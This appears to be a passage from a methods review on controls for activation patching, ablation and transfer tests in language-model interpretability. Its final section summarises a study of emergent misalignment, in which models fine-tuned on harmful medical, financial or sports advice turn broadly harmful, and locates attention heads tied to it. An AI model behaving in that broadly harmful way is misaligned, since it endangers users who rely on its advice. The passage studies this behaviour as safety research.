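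*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides activations into subspaces that share as little information as possible. It argues that these subspaces are less likely to activate dormant pathways because their training doesn't reward a large patching effect. This is plausible, but patching the subspaces at wrong sites would test it directly.

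Tanyel and Ayvaz also cite *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) for evidence that interventions can push activations outside their normal range and activate hidden pathways. Their own test shows where a learned direction differs from the network's natural effect. They write that the test does not determine whether a map of the model should show the learned direction or the natural effect.

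### Giving the wrong site the same search

Wrong-site controls often apply the same intervention elsewhere without retraining it, which is too lenient a test for a learned direction. By the approximation above, the average effect of random directions at a site is the effect of the whole state divided by the number of dimensions. This is about 0.16% of the logit difference in GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 8 and practically zero in the MLP. The learned directions removed 140.7% in the residual stream and 46.7% in the MLP, so both would look highly specific compared with random ones, although only the residual stream site carries the signal.

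A fair control repeats the whole search at a site outside the circuit, with the same objective, training prompts, number of dimensions and number of attempts, and tests the result on the same held-out templates. If the researchers tried twelve layers at the claimed kind of site and reported the best one, they should also try twelve layers for the control and report its best result.

When Makelov and colleagues trained directions in every layer, the effect was largest in layer 8 and also high in neighbouring layers. A distant layer would therefore be a weak control. Better controls are components between those thought to write and read the information, and layers with random weights in the same position.

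The MLP direction fails this standard because the same search did better in a random layer. The residual-stream direction has a much larger effect than the MLP direction, but that compares it with only one wrong site. If a researcher repeated the search at 19 comparable wrong sites, a claimed site that was no different from them would have only a 1 in 20 chance of beating them all.

The researchers should also patch the whole state at each site. If patching a learned direction works but patching the whole state has no effect, the direction's success is weak evidence that the model uses that site. Researchers should make this comparison within each template first, using source and target prompts that differ only in the relevant information. Across templates, the whole state also carries the source's wording and sentence structure, which could hide a real effect.

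Researchers could make the random baseline for a whole circuit stricter in the same way. They would rerun the search algorithm with the claimed components excluded, then compare the original circuit with the best one of the same size that the new search finds.

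## Control interventions on random heads, wrong layers and wrong source prompts

Removing a head or copying an activation can change a model's answer for reasons unrelated to the claimed circuit, even though these interventions involve no training and so can't be optimised to succeed at a wrong site. Researchers therefore repeat the intervention on other heads, at other sites or with other source prompts to measure how much of the effect is not specific to the circuit.

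*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026), a single-author preprint, applies such controls to the removal of single attention heads from GPT-2 small. The prompts list four words and then repeat the first three, as in "cat tree lamp road. cat tree lamp", and the model should continue with "road". Huang set each of the 144 heads to zero in turn and measured how far the log-probability of the right word fell, in nats. A fall of 1 nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

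### A hook that removed a mixture of heads

Researchers usually intervene through a hook, a piece of code that reads or changes an activation while the model runs. Each of the 12 heads in a layer of GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The layer joins these into a list of 768 and multiplies the list by an output matrix, which mixes the heads' outputs. To remove one head, the hook has to zero that head's 64 numbers before this multiplication.

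Huang found a hook placed after the matrix in some existing code. It zeroed 64 of the 768 mixed numbers, so it removed part of every head's contribution without fully removing any head. The invented example below has two heads that produce one number each. The matrix turns these into their sum and difference.

| Intervention | Head outputs | Mixed output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 5) | (8, −2) |
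| Head 1 zeroed before mixing | (0, 5) | (5, −5) |
| First number zeroed after mixing | (3, 5) | (0, −2) |

In the last row, head 1 still contributes to the second number, while head 2 has lost its contribution to the first.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the two hooks had a correlation of only 0.057. The five heads with the largest effects under one hook were all different from the top five under the other, which would happen 84% of the time if the two rankings were unrelated. The misplaced hook therefore revealed practically nothing about individual heads. In DistilGPT2, a smaller model with 72 heads, the correlation was 0.001 and the top fives again had no heads in common.

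Comparing the results with random heads would probably not have exposed the mistake. Zeroing a fixed set of output numbers has repeatable effects, so the five sets chosen for their large effects would tend to have larger effects than five random sets, even on new prompts. Huang instead tested the code directly on a small GPT-2 configuration. The correct hook had to zero exactly one head's numbers and leave the rest unchanged, and removing the hook had to restore the original output.

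### When accuracy cannot change

GPT-2 small completed 99.5% of the copying prompts correctly. It scored 0% on a second task, adding two numbers between 1 and 20. No intervention can lower an accuracy of 0% (a floor effect). Near 100% there is a ceiling effect, because accuracy falls only when the model ranks another word above the correct one.

The mean log-probability of the right word on the copying task was −0.83 nats, or a probability of about 0.44. The heads that Huang selected lowered it by 0.412 nats on average, enough to reduce a probability of 0.44 by a third, to 0.29. The right word could remain the model's first choice after such a drop, so accuracy might not change.

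Accuracy, like a count of flipped answers, depends on how far the right word led in the logits before the intervention. Removing a head may therefore barely change accuracy on one template and sharply reduce it on another, even if it has the same effect on the logits of both.

### Choosing heads on some prompts and testing them on others

Selecting the heads with the largest measured effects exaggerates those heads' effects. Suppose no head had any effect and each measurement had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.05 nats. The top five of 144 heads would still have an average measured effect of about 0.11 nats on the prompts used to choose them, and about zero on new prompts.

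Huang therefore chose the five heads with the largest effects on 100 discovery prompts and measured their effects on 100 held-out prompts, with the split fixed in advance. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same on both sets (a rank correlation of 0.974), so little of the ranking was due to noise. All 200 prompts use the same template, so the held-out prompts test whether the result holds for new words but not for new templates.

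### Random heads and heads from the same layers

Huang compared the selected heads with 1,000 random draws of five heads from the whole model. Huang also made 1,000 draws that replaced each selected head with an unselected one from the same layer. Each number in the table is the average effect of removing five heads one at a time, not the effect of removing all five together.

| Heads | Mean effect in nats | Middle 90% of draws |
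|---|---|---|
| Five selected heads | 0.412 | – |
| Random heads | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

None of the draws reached 0.412, which gives p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws. The selected heads had about 14 times the mean effect of random heads and 8 times that of heads from the same layers. These ratios are unstable because they grow without limit as the control's mean approaches zero. The selected heads' effect is 3.6 times the top of the range for random heads and 4.2 times the top of the range for layer-matched heads.

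Layer matching matters because removing a head may do more damage in some layers than in others. Three of the selected heads are in layer 0, one is in layer 1 and one is in layer 11, whereas random draws come mostly from the layers in between. Excluding the selected heads from the layer-matched draws prevents them from serving as their own controls.

The p-value makes these comparisons look more demanding than they are. Huang chose the five heads for their large effects, and the ranking hardly changed on new prompts, so these heads were almost certain to have larger effects than five random ones. The first control makes it unlikely that the selection picked out noise, and the second makes it unlikely that typical heads in the same layers would do as much damage, but neither shows that the selected heads carry out the copying.

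### Damage to a second task

To test whether the effect was specific to copying, Huang measured the same heads' effect on the addition problems. The log-probability of the right sum also fell, by about 0.273 nats, which was 0.139 nats less than the drop on copying. Random heads showed a difference at least as large in about 8% of draws (p = 0.078). Huang then ran a larger test with 500 prompts per task, having committed in advance to reporting the result. The difference shrank to 0.056 nats (p = 0.274), although the selected heads still had a larger effect on copying than both kinds of control. In DistilGPT2 the difference was 0.492 nats (p = 0.001).

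The positions of the selected heads in GPT-2 small also suggest a general role. Four of the five are in the first two layers, where they can affect many later components. Although the task is a simple case of induction, the five include neither of the Induction Heads, 5.5 and 5.9, that Nainani and colleagues examined in the IOI circuit. Zero ablation can also cause damage itself, and Huang did not repeat the test with mean ablation.

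But addition is a poor comparison task because GPT-2 small can't add, so a lower probability for the right sum doesn't show that the heads help compute it. Log-probability also responds more strongly when the starting probability is low. Suppose removing a head lowers the right token's logit by 0.5 and leaves all other logits unchanged. The token's log-probability falls by 0.31 nats if its starting probability is 0.44, but by 0.50 nats if it is 0.0006, which is typical of the addition problems. The same disturbance therefore looks larger on addition, which makes specificity harder to detect. A fairer comparison would use a task that the model does well, with similar starting probabilities.

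### One effect and a range of controls

In the preprint *Confidence Without Cause*, Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026) compared one effect with several controls. They gave the 2024 model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct sets of four physics problems that differ only in an irrelevant detail. In one set, the correct answer is a torque of 6.928 newton metres, and the problem also mentions a separate machine whose torque is 3.5, 6.9, 10 or 14, depending on the version. The model answered all four versions incorrectly, but the log-probability of the correct answer was 10 nats lower when the machine's torque was 6.9 than when it was 3.5.

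On 20 sets with large drops of this kind, the researchers knocked out four attention heads in layer 16 and measured how much of the drop disappeared. A recovery of 1 means the drop is gone, and a recovery above 1 means the irrelevant number raises the probability of the right answer. Knocking out all four heads gave a mean recovery of 1.870, and knocking out head 11 alone gave 1.848. The last column shows 1.848 divided by the result of each control.

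| Control | Recovery | Head 11's effect ÷ control |
|---|---|---|
| Random changes of the same size at the same site | 0.021 | 88 |
| Several heads in layer 4 | 0.097 | 19 |
| The knockout repeated in layer 10 | 0.374 | 4.9 |
| Activation from a problem with the same answer | 0.405 | 4.6 |
| Head 11 of layer 15 | 0.540 | 3.4 |
| Activation from a problem whose irrelevant detail has little effect | 0.590 | 3.1 |
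| Activation from an unrelated problem | −0.037 | – |

A researcher could accurately describe the effect as almost 90 times the background level by reporting only the first control, or as three times by reporting only the problem with a harmless detail. The two comparisons rule out different explanations.

The random changes show that disturbing the site by that amount is not enough to remove the drop. This is a weak control, for the same reason that random directions are a weak comparison for optimised ones.

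The knockouts in other layers show that removing just any head would not have as large an effect. Mishra and colleagues also describe the effect as one layer wide, because head 11 gives 0.540 in layer 15 and −0.049 in layer 17. But these are different heads that share a number, and the two results don't show what the remaining heads in those layers do. The researchers would have to test every head in both layers to support this claim.

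The source controls test whether the content of the new activation matters. A source with the same answer checks for an effect of the answer. The harmless-detail source checks whether activations from any problem with an irrelevant detail would have the same effect. It produced 32% of head 11's effect, and Mishra and colleagues attribute the other 68% specifically to sensitivity to the detail. This calculation assumes that patching and knocking out a head have the same nonspecific effect, and that the specific and nonspecific effects are additive.

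The result for the unrelated problem is harder to interpret. Mishra and colleagues expected no effect and found none. But if head 11 causes the drop by passing on information about the irrelevant number, replacing its output with unrelated content should remove that information too. If the patch covered the same head and positions as the knockout, the knockout may work partly by pushing the activation to an unusual value.

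Recoveries well above 1 raise the same concern. The ideal recovery is 1, so overshooting inflates a ratio based on 1.848. When the researchers capped each set's recovery at 1, the average for the four heads fell to 0.969, about 1.6 times the uncapped 0.590 from the harmless-detail source.

The researchers also checked that the knockout didn't simply break the model. Accuracy on 40 other sets went from 70.0% to 71.3%. They report one planned source control as unmeasured because an error in choosing the sources left it with no usable data.

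### Random heads with large effects

The average effect of random heads can be close to zero even when individual draws have large effects in both directions. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, July 2026), a single-author preprint, reports a case where this matters.

Xun trained small models to predict how setting one variable would change another. The prompts in the patching experiment contained misleading records, in which the two variables moved in opposite directions although raising one raises the other. Blanking out these records improved the predictions. Xun then patched activations from runs with blank records into runs with the original records and measured how much of the improvement this reproduced.

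In Xun's experiment, eight components selected on one group of test cases produced 20% of the improvement on another group, with a 95% interval from −43% to 67%. Random sets of only three heads in one layer had effects of about 40% in absolute size. The average for random components was probably close to −5%, since the selected components scored 25 percentage points higher in the main comparison. A researcher who saw only that average might have thought 20% was well above the background level. The result failed the test that Xun had set beforehand (p = 0.19), and Xun reports that the search did not isolate a small circuit.

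The effect of removing selected heads can also exceed that of every random set and still be small. In *Fixed-Interface State Transfer Reveals Reuse in Controlled Routing*, an April 2026 preprint, Lu, Jiang and colleagues studied a 24-layer GPT-2 model on a task where a control token determines whether to add, subtract or copy. With a state copied from another prompt, the model reached 79.9% accuracy, 46.6 percentage points above the 33.3% expected from guessing. Removing 12 selected heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, more than removing any of 60 random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The random sets lowered it by 0.4 points on average and by 1.5 at most. But the 12 heads account for less than a tenth of the 46.6-point gain.

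### Source prompts with the same rule and different words

The expected result of a source control depends on what information the activation is supposed to carry. In the workshop paper *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel (2026) studied a task with word patterns such as "cat lamp cat". The prompt gives one or more complete examples, then the first two words of a new one, and the model has to repeat the first word. Earlier work had described a three-stage circuit whose middle stage works out the rule.

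Wessel patched activations from prompts with ten examples into prompts with one. The table gives accuracy after patching different heads in three models, two from 2024 and one from 2025.

| Patched heads | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5% | 59.5% | 27.0% |
| Random heads outside the circuit | 9.0% | 66.5% | 30.0% |
| Circuit heads, all stages | 87.5% | 94.5% | 95.5% |
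| Middle stage, source with the same words | 70.5% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Middle stage, source with different words | 54.0% | 83.0% | 56.0% |

The random-head control makes it unlikely that activations from a ten-example prompt help regardless of which heads they are patched into. It also provides a better baseline than the unpatched model, because patching random heads lowered accuracy by 7.5 points in Gemma and raised it by 7 in Llama. Wessel matched the number of heads but not their layers, so some of the random heads may be in layers with little influence at that position. That would make the control too easy to outperform.

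The last row uses a source that follows the same rule as the target but shares no words with it, so the patch can't copy the answer word. Patching from this source kept all of the middle stage's improvement in Llama, 69% in Gemma and 52% in Qwen. Wessel's methods appendix lists this as a negative control, so the source with the same words must score higher before the effect is attributed to the circuit. Llama would fail that requirement because both sources gave 83.0%. Yet Wessel takes the equal scores as evidence that these heads carry the rule independently of the words, which is the more convincing interpretation.

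If the heads carry a rule, patching from a source prompt with different words should succeed, and patching from one with a different rule should fail. If the heads carry the answer word, patching from a source prompt with different words should fail. Researchers need to write down the expected result for each source prompt before patching.

### Wrong sites where nothing could happen

A control at the wrong site can make a claim look specific only because the intervention cannot have an effect there. Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested models that judge how a speaker sounds, for example whether a sentence is a question or a statement. They replaced the activation at the last token with one from a recording of the opposite kind. In the late layers they had chosen, this shifted the log-odds of the answer by between 0.47 and 3.38 in the expected direction. In layer 1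 the shift was close to zero, and they conclude that the shift is not a general effect of swapping activations.

Layer 1 is a poor control, though. Both prompts end in the same instructions, and by layer 1 the model has had little opportunity to move information about the recording to the last token, so the swap probably exchanged two nearly identical activations. Researchers can check this by measuring the difference between the two activations. They can then choose a wrong site where the difference is about as large as at the claimed site.

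Patching a late layer can have no effect for another reason. Lu and colleagues got their 79.9% by copying the state at the control token after layer 0. The gain shrank at later layers and disappeared at layer 23, the last one. It had to disappear there because the model produces the answer at a later token, and no attention heads remain to pass information to it from the control token. The middle layers are a more informative comparison because a patch there can still affect the answer.

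This also affects Xun's conclusion that attending to the misleading records differs from being influenced by them. Patching at the records' positions produced nearly all of the improvement in early layers but exactly none in the last layer, where attention to the records was highest. However, if the patch changed the layer's output, it was applied after that layer's attention had been computed, so the effect in the last layer had to be zero.

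Some positive results are also unavoidable. Attention heads read an earlier token only through its keys, which determine how much attention it gets, and its values, which carry the information. Lu and colleagues took the control token's keys and values from a run that scored 79.9% and put them into a weaker run, which then also scored exactly 79.9%. They describe this as exact sufficiency, but if the replacement covered every layer, no other result was possible, because the runs differed only at that token and later tokens had no other access to it. Replacing only the keys or only the values in the successful run is more informative. Accuracy fell to 72.3% with the weaker run's keys and to 61.1% with its values, so the values mattered more.

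### Wrong sites that the circuit also uses

A wrong site is also an unfair control if it belongs to the mechanism, because its effect will be large and the claimed site will look less specific than it is. In layer 0, Lu and colleagues got 78.9% by copying only the MLP's output at the control token, almost as much as by copying the whole state. That output is part of the state that the main intervention copied, so a researcher who used the MLP as a wrong site would wrongly conclude that the location hardly matters. The attention output at the same token and layer is a much better control. Copying only that output gave 34.4%, close to guessing.

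The 0.374 from layer 10 in the physics study is harder to interpret. Those heads may cause general damage, or they may supply information that head 11 in layer 16 uses. Mishra and colleagues could distinguish the two by knocking out the layer-10 heads while holding head 11's output at its normal value. If the recovery disappeared, the layer-10 heads would work through the claimed mechanism and would be an unfair control. If it remained, they would have a separate effect.

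Huang's layer-matched control heads raise a similar problem. The cutoff of five heads was a choice, and the heads ranked just below it may also help with copying. Some of them can appear among the controls and raise the control average.

The result at a wrong site also depends on whether researchers train the vectors there. On a simpler task with only addition and subtraction, Lu and colleagues reached 91.1% by copying a state at the control token. They then trained the vectors at other tokens and reached about 95% at each of three wrong positions. One of these positions took no more training to pass 91.1% than the control token did. As with optimised directions, success after training doesn't show that the model normally keeps the information there.

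### Repeating the controls on a new template

Controls run on the discovery template don't show how large the background effect of removing heads is on another template. Suppose removing a circuit's heads lowers the log-probability of the right answer on both templates, but the effect of removing other heads from the same layers also differs between the templates.

| | Circuit heads | Layer-matched heads | Difference |
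|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery template | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| New template | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

On the new template, the part of the circuit's effect that exceeds the control is only 29% of its original size. The total effect is 75% of its original size, which on its own would suggest good transfer, but most of it is damage that intervening on other heads in the same layers would also cause.

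Mishra and colleagues tested their four heads on ten further sets of problems, but they report controls only for the original 20. Mean recovery on the new sets was 2.177. In five of these sets, the irrelevant detail had different units from the answer, and recovery was above 0.5 for all five. In the other five, the prompts expressed the same quantity in different units, and recovery was below 0.35 for four of them. Despite the high mean, the heads therefore largely failed to transfer to the second kind of problem. Without controls on the new sets, the success on the first kind could be a general effect of removing heads from layer 16.

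Researchers should use the same draws of random heads on both templates, so that they don't mistake a difference between draws for a difference between templates. They should match wrong sites across templates by role, as they match the circuit's own token positions. They also need to check again, on the new template, that each wrong site isn't inert and that the circuit doesn't use it.

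## Moving an activation from one prompt into another

Researchers who say that an attention head represents addition usually rely on experiments within single prompts. These experiments show that removing the head impairs addition, that its activations indicate which operation the prompt specifies, and that restoring those activations repairs the damage. If the head holds an instruction to add, moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add instead of subtract.

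Quirke (2026), in *Ablation-Reversible Heads Don't Transfer*, tested heads that had passed all three checks and found none that clearly did this. Quirke posted the preprint in June 2026 and has since revised it. It covers three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral, all released before 2025) and five families of simple problems: arithmetic, comparisons, properties of digits, dates and clock times. Quirke ran full transfer tests in roughly 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem family.

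### Four kinds of evidence about a head

To test whether a head was necessary, Quirke set its output to zero at every token and measured the drop in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats. Quirke then subtracted the largest drop that zeroing the head caused in any other family, ranked the heads by the result, and studied the top five in each combination. Quirke classified these five as cleanly selective in 11 of the 15 combinations.

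Readability means that a simple classifier can identify the task in a prompt from the activations. Quirke's classifier compared each activation with the average for each problem family and chose the nearest. Using all five heads, it identified the right family between 76% and 93% of the time. But random heads from the same layers separated the families at least as well, so readability hardly distinguishes the selected heads from others in those layers.

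For repair within the same prompt, Quirke zeroed the heads everywhere and then restored their original activations at some of the token positions:

recovery = (damage − damage left after restoring) ÷ damage

Restoring every position would undo the ablation and always give a recovery of 1. Restoring only some positions shows where a head matters. A head that matters while the model processes the prompt might hold the requested computation, whereas one that matters only at the answer tokens probably affects how the model scores or writes the answer. Even a perfect recovery doesn't reveal what the head carries, because the restored activation comes from the same prompt and contains everything it did before.

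Transfer is the only one of the four tests that puts an activation into a prompt that calls for something else.

### Controls for a transfer test

In Quirke's main test, the source and target prompts share a template and a set of possible answers but require opposite computations. The invented examples below show this test and three controls for the target prompt "What time is it 2 hours before 3:00?", where the right answer is 1:00.

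| Test | Time the source prompt asks for | Source's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Main test | 2 hours after 3:00 | 5:00 |
| Same-computation control | 2 hours before 7:00 | 5:00 |
| Same-answer control | 2 hours after 11:00 | 1:00 |
| Same-prompt control | 2 hours before 3:00 | 1:00 |

If the patch in the main test makes 5:00 more likely, the head may have carried "add", the answer 5:00, or general information about the source prompt. In the same-computation control, both prompts subtract, so a rise in 5:00 can't come from a switch to addition. The same-prompt control puts the target's own activation back, to check that patching itself doesn't change the output. A matched-random control changes the activation by the same amount in a random direction, to measure the effect of disturbance alone.

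Quirke considers the same-answer control important and underused. If the output changes as much under this control as in the main test, Quirke attributes the effect to the answer or to broad context, and a convincing case of transfer would need the output to stay the same under the control. In the example, however, a head that carried "add" should also move the model from 1:00 to 5:00 under this control, while a head that carried only the answer would leave it at 1:00. Researchers therefore have to record which answer becomes more likely, because the size of the change doesn't distinguish the two.

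Another way to separate content from computation is to take the activation from a different problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (2026) describes moving activations from a run with step-by-step reasoning into a run without it. If both runs answer the same question, the patch might help only because it carries over that question's numbers. The paper therefore also tests patches from a different, randomly chosen question. If these patches help, the benefit can't depend entirely on the numbers in the question being answered, but it could come from anything else that runs with written reasoning have in common.

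### The clock-time heads

Clock times in Qwen looked like a promising case. Removing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer by 1.875 nats, compared with at most 0.486 nats on any other family. Restoring the heads at all prompt positions recovered 72.2% of this loss. The result was clearer for the highest-ranked head, 0.0 (layer 0, head 0). Restoring it in the second half of the prompt recovered 81.6% of the loss from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions recovered only 5.7%.

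Quirke then moved this head's activations from prompts that add hours into prompts that subtract them. The log-probability of the source prompt's answer rose by 1.209 nats, making it about 3.4 times as probable. Its score relative to the right answer rose by 1.489 nats, so the right answer's log-probability must have fallen by about 0.28 nats. Without further controls, this would look like transfer, because both probabilities changed in the predicted direction and the head had already passed the tests of necessity, readability and repair.

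But when the source and target prompts required the same operation, the source's answer still rose by 1.338 nats. The increase therefore doesn't depend on a change of operation. The share of prompts on which the right answer ranked first also fell from 0.625 to 0.500 in this control. Moving all five heads gave the same pattern, with the source's answer rising by 1.328 nats in the main test and 1.600 in the control.

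The patch boosted impossible times and answers in the wrong format along with the source's answer, which is further evidence against a specific switch to addition. Quirke concludes that the patch transfers broad context from the source prompt. This is plausible because the head is in layer 0, where heads receive only the tokens and their positions. Replacing such a head's output throughout the prompt may therefore have much the same effect as changing some of the prompt's words.

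A same-prompt control would not have revealed the problem, because it introduces no context from another prompt. A matched-random control might not have revealed it either, since a random change doesn't carry the source prompt's words or numbers.

### Good repair without transfer

Five other heads recovered at least 95% of their own damage at prompt positions but also failed to transfer:

| Model and family | Head | Recovery | Change in source's answer (nats) |
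|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, digits | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparisons | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparisons | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparisons | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Only the Mistral comparison head had a noticeable effect in the predicted direction. It increased the source answer's score relative to the right answer by 0.236 nats, but a control in which both prompts asked for the same relation increased it by 0.279 nats.

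Quirke suggests that heads of this kind help the model process a prompt correctly but don't store an instruction that works in other prompts. Redundancy is another possible explanation. If several heads carry the requested operation, replacing the activation of one may have no effect because the others still carry the target prompt's operation.

Arithmetic in Qwen shows why it helps to find out what a head does, and where, before testing transfer. Moving the top five heads' activations at the last four tokens raised the source prompt's answer by 0.460 nats and reduced the share of right answers ranked first from 0.969 to 0.881. Almost all of this effect came from head 23.12. Restoring that head at the prompt positions repaired only 0.022 of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer positions repaired all of it. The head seems to promote particular answers rather than select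 an operation. It is also not specific to arithmetic, since removing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10.0% of answers in another family.

### Positive controls with function vectors

These failures mean little if the test could not have detected a successful transfer. A natural positive control is a function vector, which Todd and colleagues introduced in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023). They gave models several examples of a task, such as words paired with their opposites, and measured how strongly each attention head influenced the answer. They then selected a small set of heads, A, with large effects across many tasks. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

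function vector = Σ (average output of head h), summed over the heads h in A

Adding the vector to a prompt without examples can make the model perform the task.

In Quirke's positive control, a function vector raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800 when the prompt left the task unspecified, but it failed when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite. The transfer tests on heads used prompts that specified the opposite computation, so the control failed under the condition closest to those tests. A function vector also combines many heads, whereas Quirke moved one to five. The function vector's success therefore doesn't show that the test would detect transfer from so few heads.

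Quirke trained a small two-layer model from scratch as another positive control, but the control worked for only one of three random seeds. That success shows that the test can detect a transferable state in some model, but it gives little evidence of how often the test would miss one in a model with 7 billion parameters.

Quirke also examined a subspace of head 14.15 in Qwen that responds to several kinds of ordering, such as largest and smallest or earlier and later. Adding a signal from this subspace at layer 18 raised the source prompt's answer by 0.222 nats, and larger doses had larger effects. But it didn't change the answer on any of the ten prompts where the leading candidates were already close, and same-answer controls could move the output by a similar amount. Quirke concludes that this result doesn't validate the test's sensitivity.

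The IOI circuit would be a closer positive control, because moving the output of only four S-Inhibition Heads made GPT-2 small prefer the wrong name on average. That output indicates a position rather than an operation such as addition, but the result shows that moving the output of a few heads can override the target prompt.

Wessel's positive result with word patterns is closer to Quirke's unspecified prompts, because source and target followed the same rule, so the patch didn't have to overcome a different one. Patching only the final-stage heads raised Gemma's accuracy on the "cat lamp cat" pattern to 67%, compared with 88% for patching all three stages. Wessel argues that if the final-stage heads only injected the answer word, accuracy would have reached the 99% that the model achieves with ten examples, so the shortfall implies a computed rule. But an incomplete transfer of the answer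 word would also fall short of 99%.

### Function vectors in different templates

A positive control for a claim about templates must itself work across templates. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) tested function vectors on 56 ordered pairs of templates in six models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for opposites had an accuracy of 0.738 in the template it came from and 0.744 in other templates. For naming a country's capital, accuracy fell from 0.665 to 0.632. The largest drop in that model was 0.176, for translation from English to Spanish.

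These results include only tasks whose vector first worked well enough in its source template. This is a reasonable condition for studying transfer, but the small gaps don't apply to the excluded tasks. Vectors that worked well in their source template also tended to work well in others, so many apparent failures of transfer may come from a poor vector rather than an incompatible template.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (2026) suggests caution about larger changes of format. It compared function vectors across concepts and question formats. In Llama 3.1 70B, the vectors clustered by format instead of concept, and those within a format had an average cosine similarity of 0.90. Vectors selected for consistency across formats tracked the concept better. The two papers measured different things, since vectors can differ in direction and still produce the right answer. But a function vector that works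 across several wordings may not be a suitable positive control for a larger change, such as from an open question to multiple choice.

### When a patch moves too little

A transfer test can also fail because the information is spread over more places than the patch covers. Cheng and Zhang (2026) report an example in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*, an unreviewed preprint by two high-school students. They gave Llama-3.2-3B five examples of a task, such as writing words in capitals, followed by a new input. A classifier could identify the task perfectly from the activation at the last example token, but replacing that activation with one from another task, at any of the 28 layers, never made the model perform the other task.

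They then replaced activations at many positions at once in layer 8. In one case, the source task was capitalising a word and the target task was repeating it:

| Positions replaced | Switched to the source task |
|---|---|
| Inputs of all examples | 0% |
| Outputs of all examples | 94% |
| All example tokens | 96% |

A researcher who tested only single positions could have concluded that the model has no transferable task state. But the result holds for only a few tasks. The average over all 56 ordered task pairs was 16.7%, and only seven pairs reached 50%.

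The patch may also transfer the form of the answer rather than the operation. Capitalising a word is the same operation with or without a final full stop, but patching between those two versions succeeded 0% of the time. Cheng and Zhang therefore propose that the example outputs carry a template for the answer. Their controls give some evidence that the transfer is specific, since random sources and noise had no effect. But shuffling the positions still gave 55% on the capitalising and repeating pair, which is hard to reconcile with their statement that every control gave 0%.

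Some of Quirke's tests patched all prompt positions, so they avoid the narrowest version of this problem. But the patches moved only a few heads at a time. Quirke acknowledges that the results would look the same if the requested computation were stored in MLP layers or across many heads.

The composed-task test, which used problems that combine simpler computations, had no successes in 32 attempts. Quirke gives an upper bound of 0.109 from a two-sided 95% interval, so the data are still compatible with a success rate of about one in nine. The one-sided calculation used earlier for templates would give 0.089. Both bounds apply only to that intervention on that kind of problem, and both would be higher if the attempts were closely related.

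Each problem family has only 25 items in a fixed template. Because the source and target prompts were so similar, differences in wording can't explain why the heads failed to transfer. But because the sets are small and uniform, a head that Quirke found selective or repairable might not be so with other wording.

### Moving activations between fine-tuned models

Researchers have also used transplants to argue that separately trained models share a circuit. In the October 2026 preprint *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples develops broadly harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations.

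Researchers calculated the average difference between each model's activations on harmful and harmless responses. They then moved the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this shifted the activation at layer 23 in the harmful direction. Three of the five highest-ranked heads were the same in all three models.

The models started from the same weights, and the search used the same 50 pairs of responses for each, all written by the medical model. Some of the overlap may come from these shared conditions. Running the search on a model fine-tuned on harmless advice would show how much.

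The causal evidence is stronger. In each model, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of the five selected heads with those of the same heads in the original model, then let the patched model write freely. For comparison, they did the same with ten random sets that had as many heads in each layer as the selected set. The table shows the share of responses that a language-model judge rated as both misaligned and coherent.

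| | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Selected heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Random heads replaced, average | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The selected heads did better than all ten random sets in every model. Ten sets are too few to reach the 5% level for one model, but the result occurred in all three. The misalignment rate fell while the number of coherent responses rose, so the drop wasn't caused by the models writing nonsense.

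To test whether the heads work alike, Haseeb and Tahir moved the three shared heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another while both processed the same text. They measured the preference for a fixed harmful response over a harmless one:

recovery = (preference with donor heads − preference with original heads) ÷ (target's normal preference − preference with original heads)

A recovery of 1 means the donor's heads have the same effect as the target's own. Average recovery ranged from 0.59, for medical heads in the finance model, to 1.19, for sports heads in the medical model.

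Small denominators inflate some of these ratios. In the medical model, the heads changed the average preference by only 0.057 nats per token, and recovery on individual prompts ranged from 0.11 to 2.73. Dividing the average effects instead of averaging the ratios lowers recovery for sports heads in the medical model from 1.19 to about 0.96.

A positive recovery also doesn't always mean that harmful behaviour transferred. On one of the nine prompts, the shared heads reduced the preference for the harmful response in all three models, and a donor that reproduced this reduction still counted as a success. The result shows only that the heads respond similarly to the same text, not that they carry misalignment from one model to another.

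### Benign controls and nine test prompts

Haseeb and Tahir also fine-tuned a model on harmless medical advice and replaced the same five heads as in the medical model. On ten validation pairs, its average preference for harmful responses barely changed, from −0.151 to −0.147, which suggests that the replacement doesn't lower this preference in every fine-tuned model. In a separate pilot with other prompts, the harmless model gave no misaligned responses in 112 attempts, so the pilot couldn't test whether an intervention would reduce their rate.

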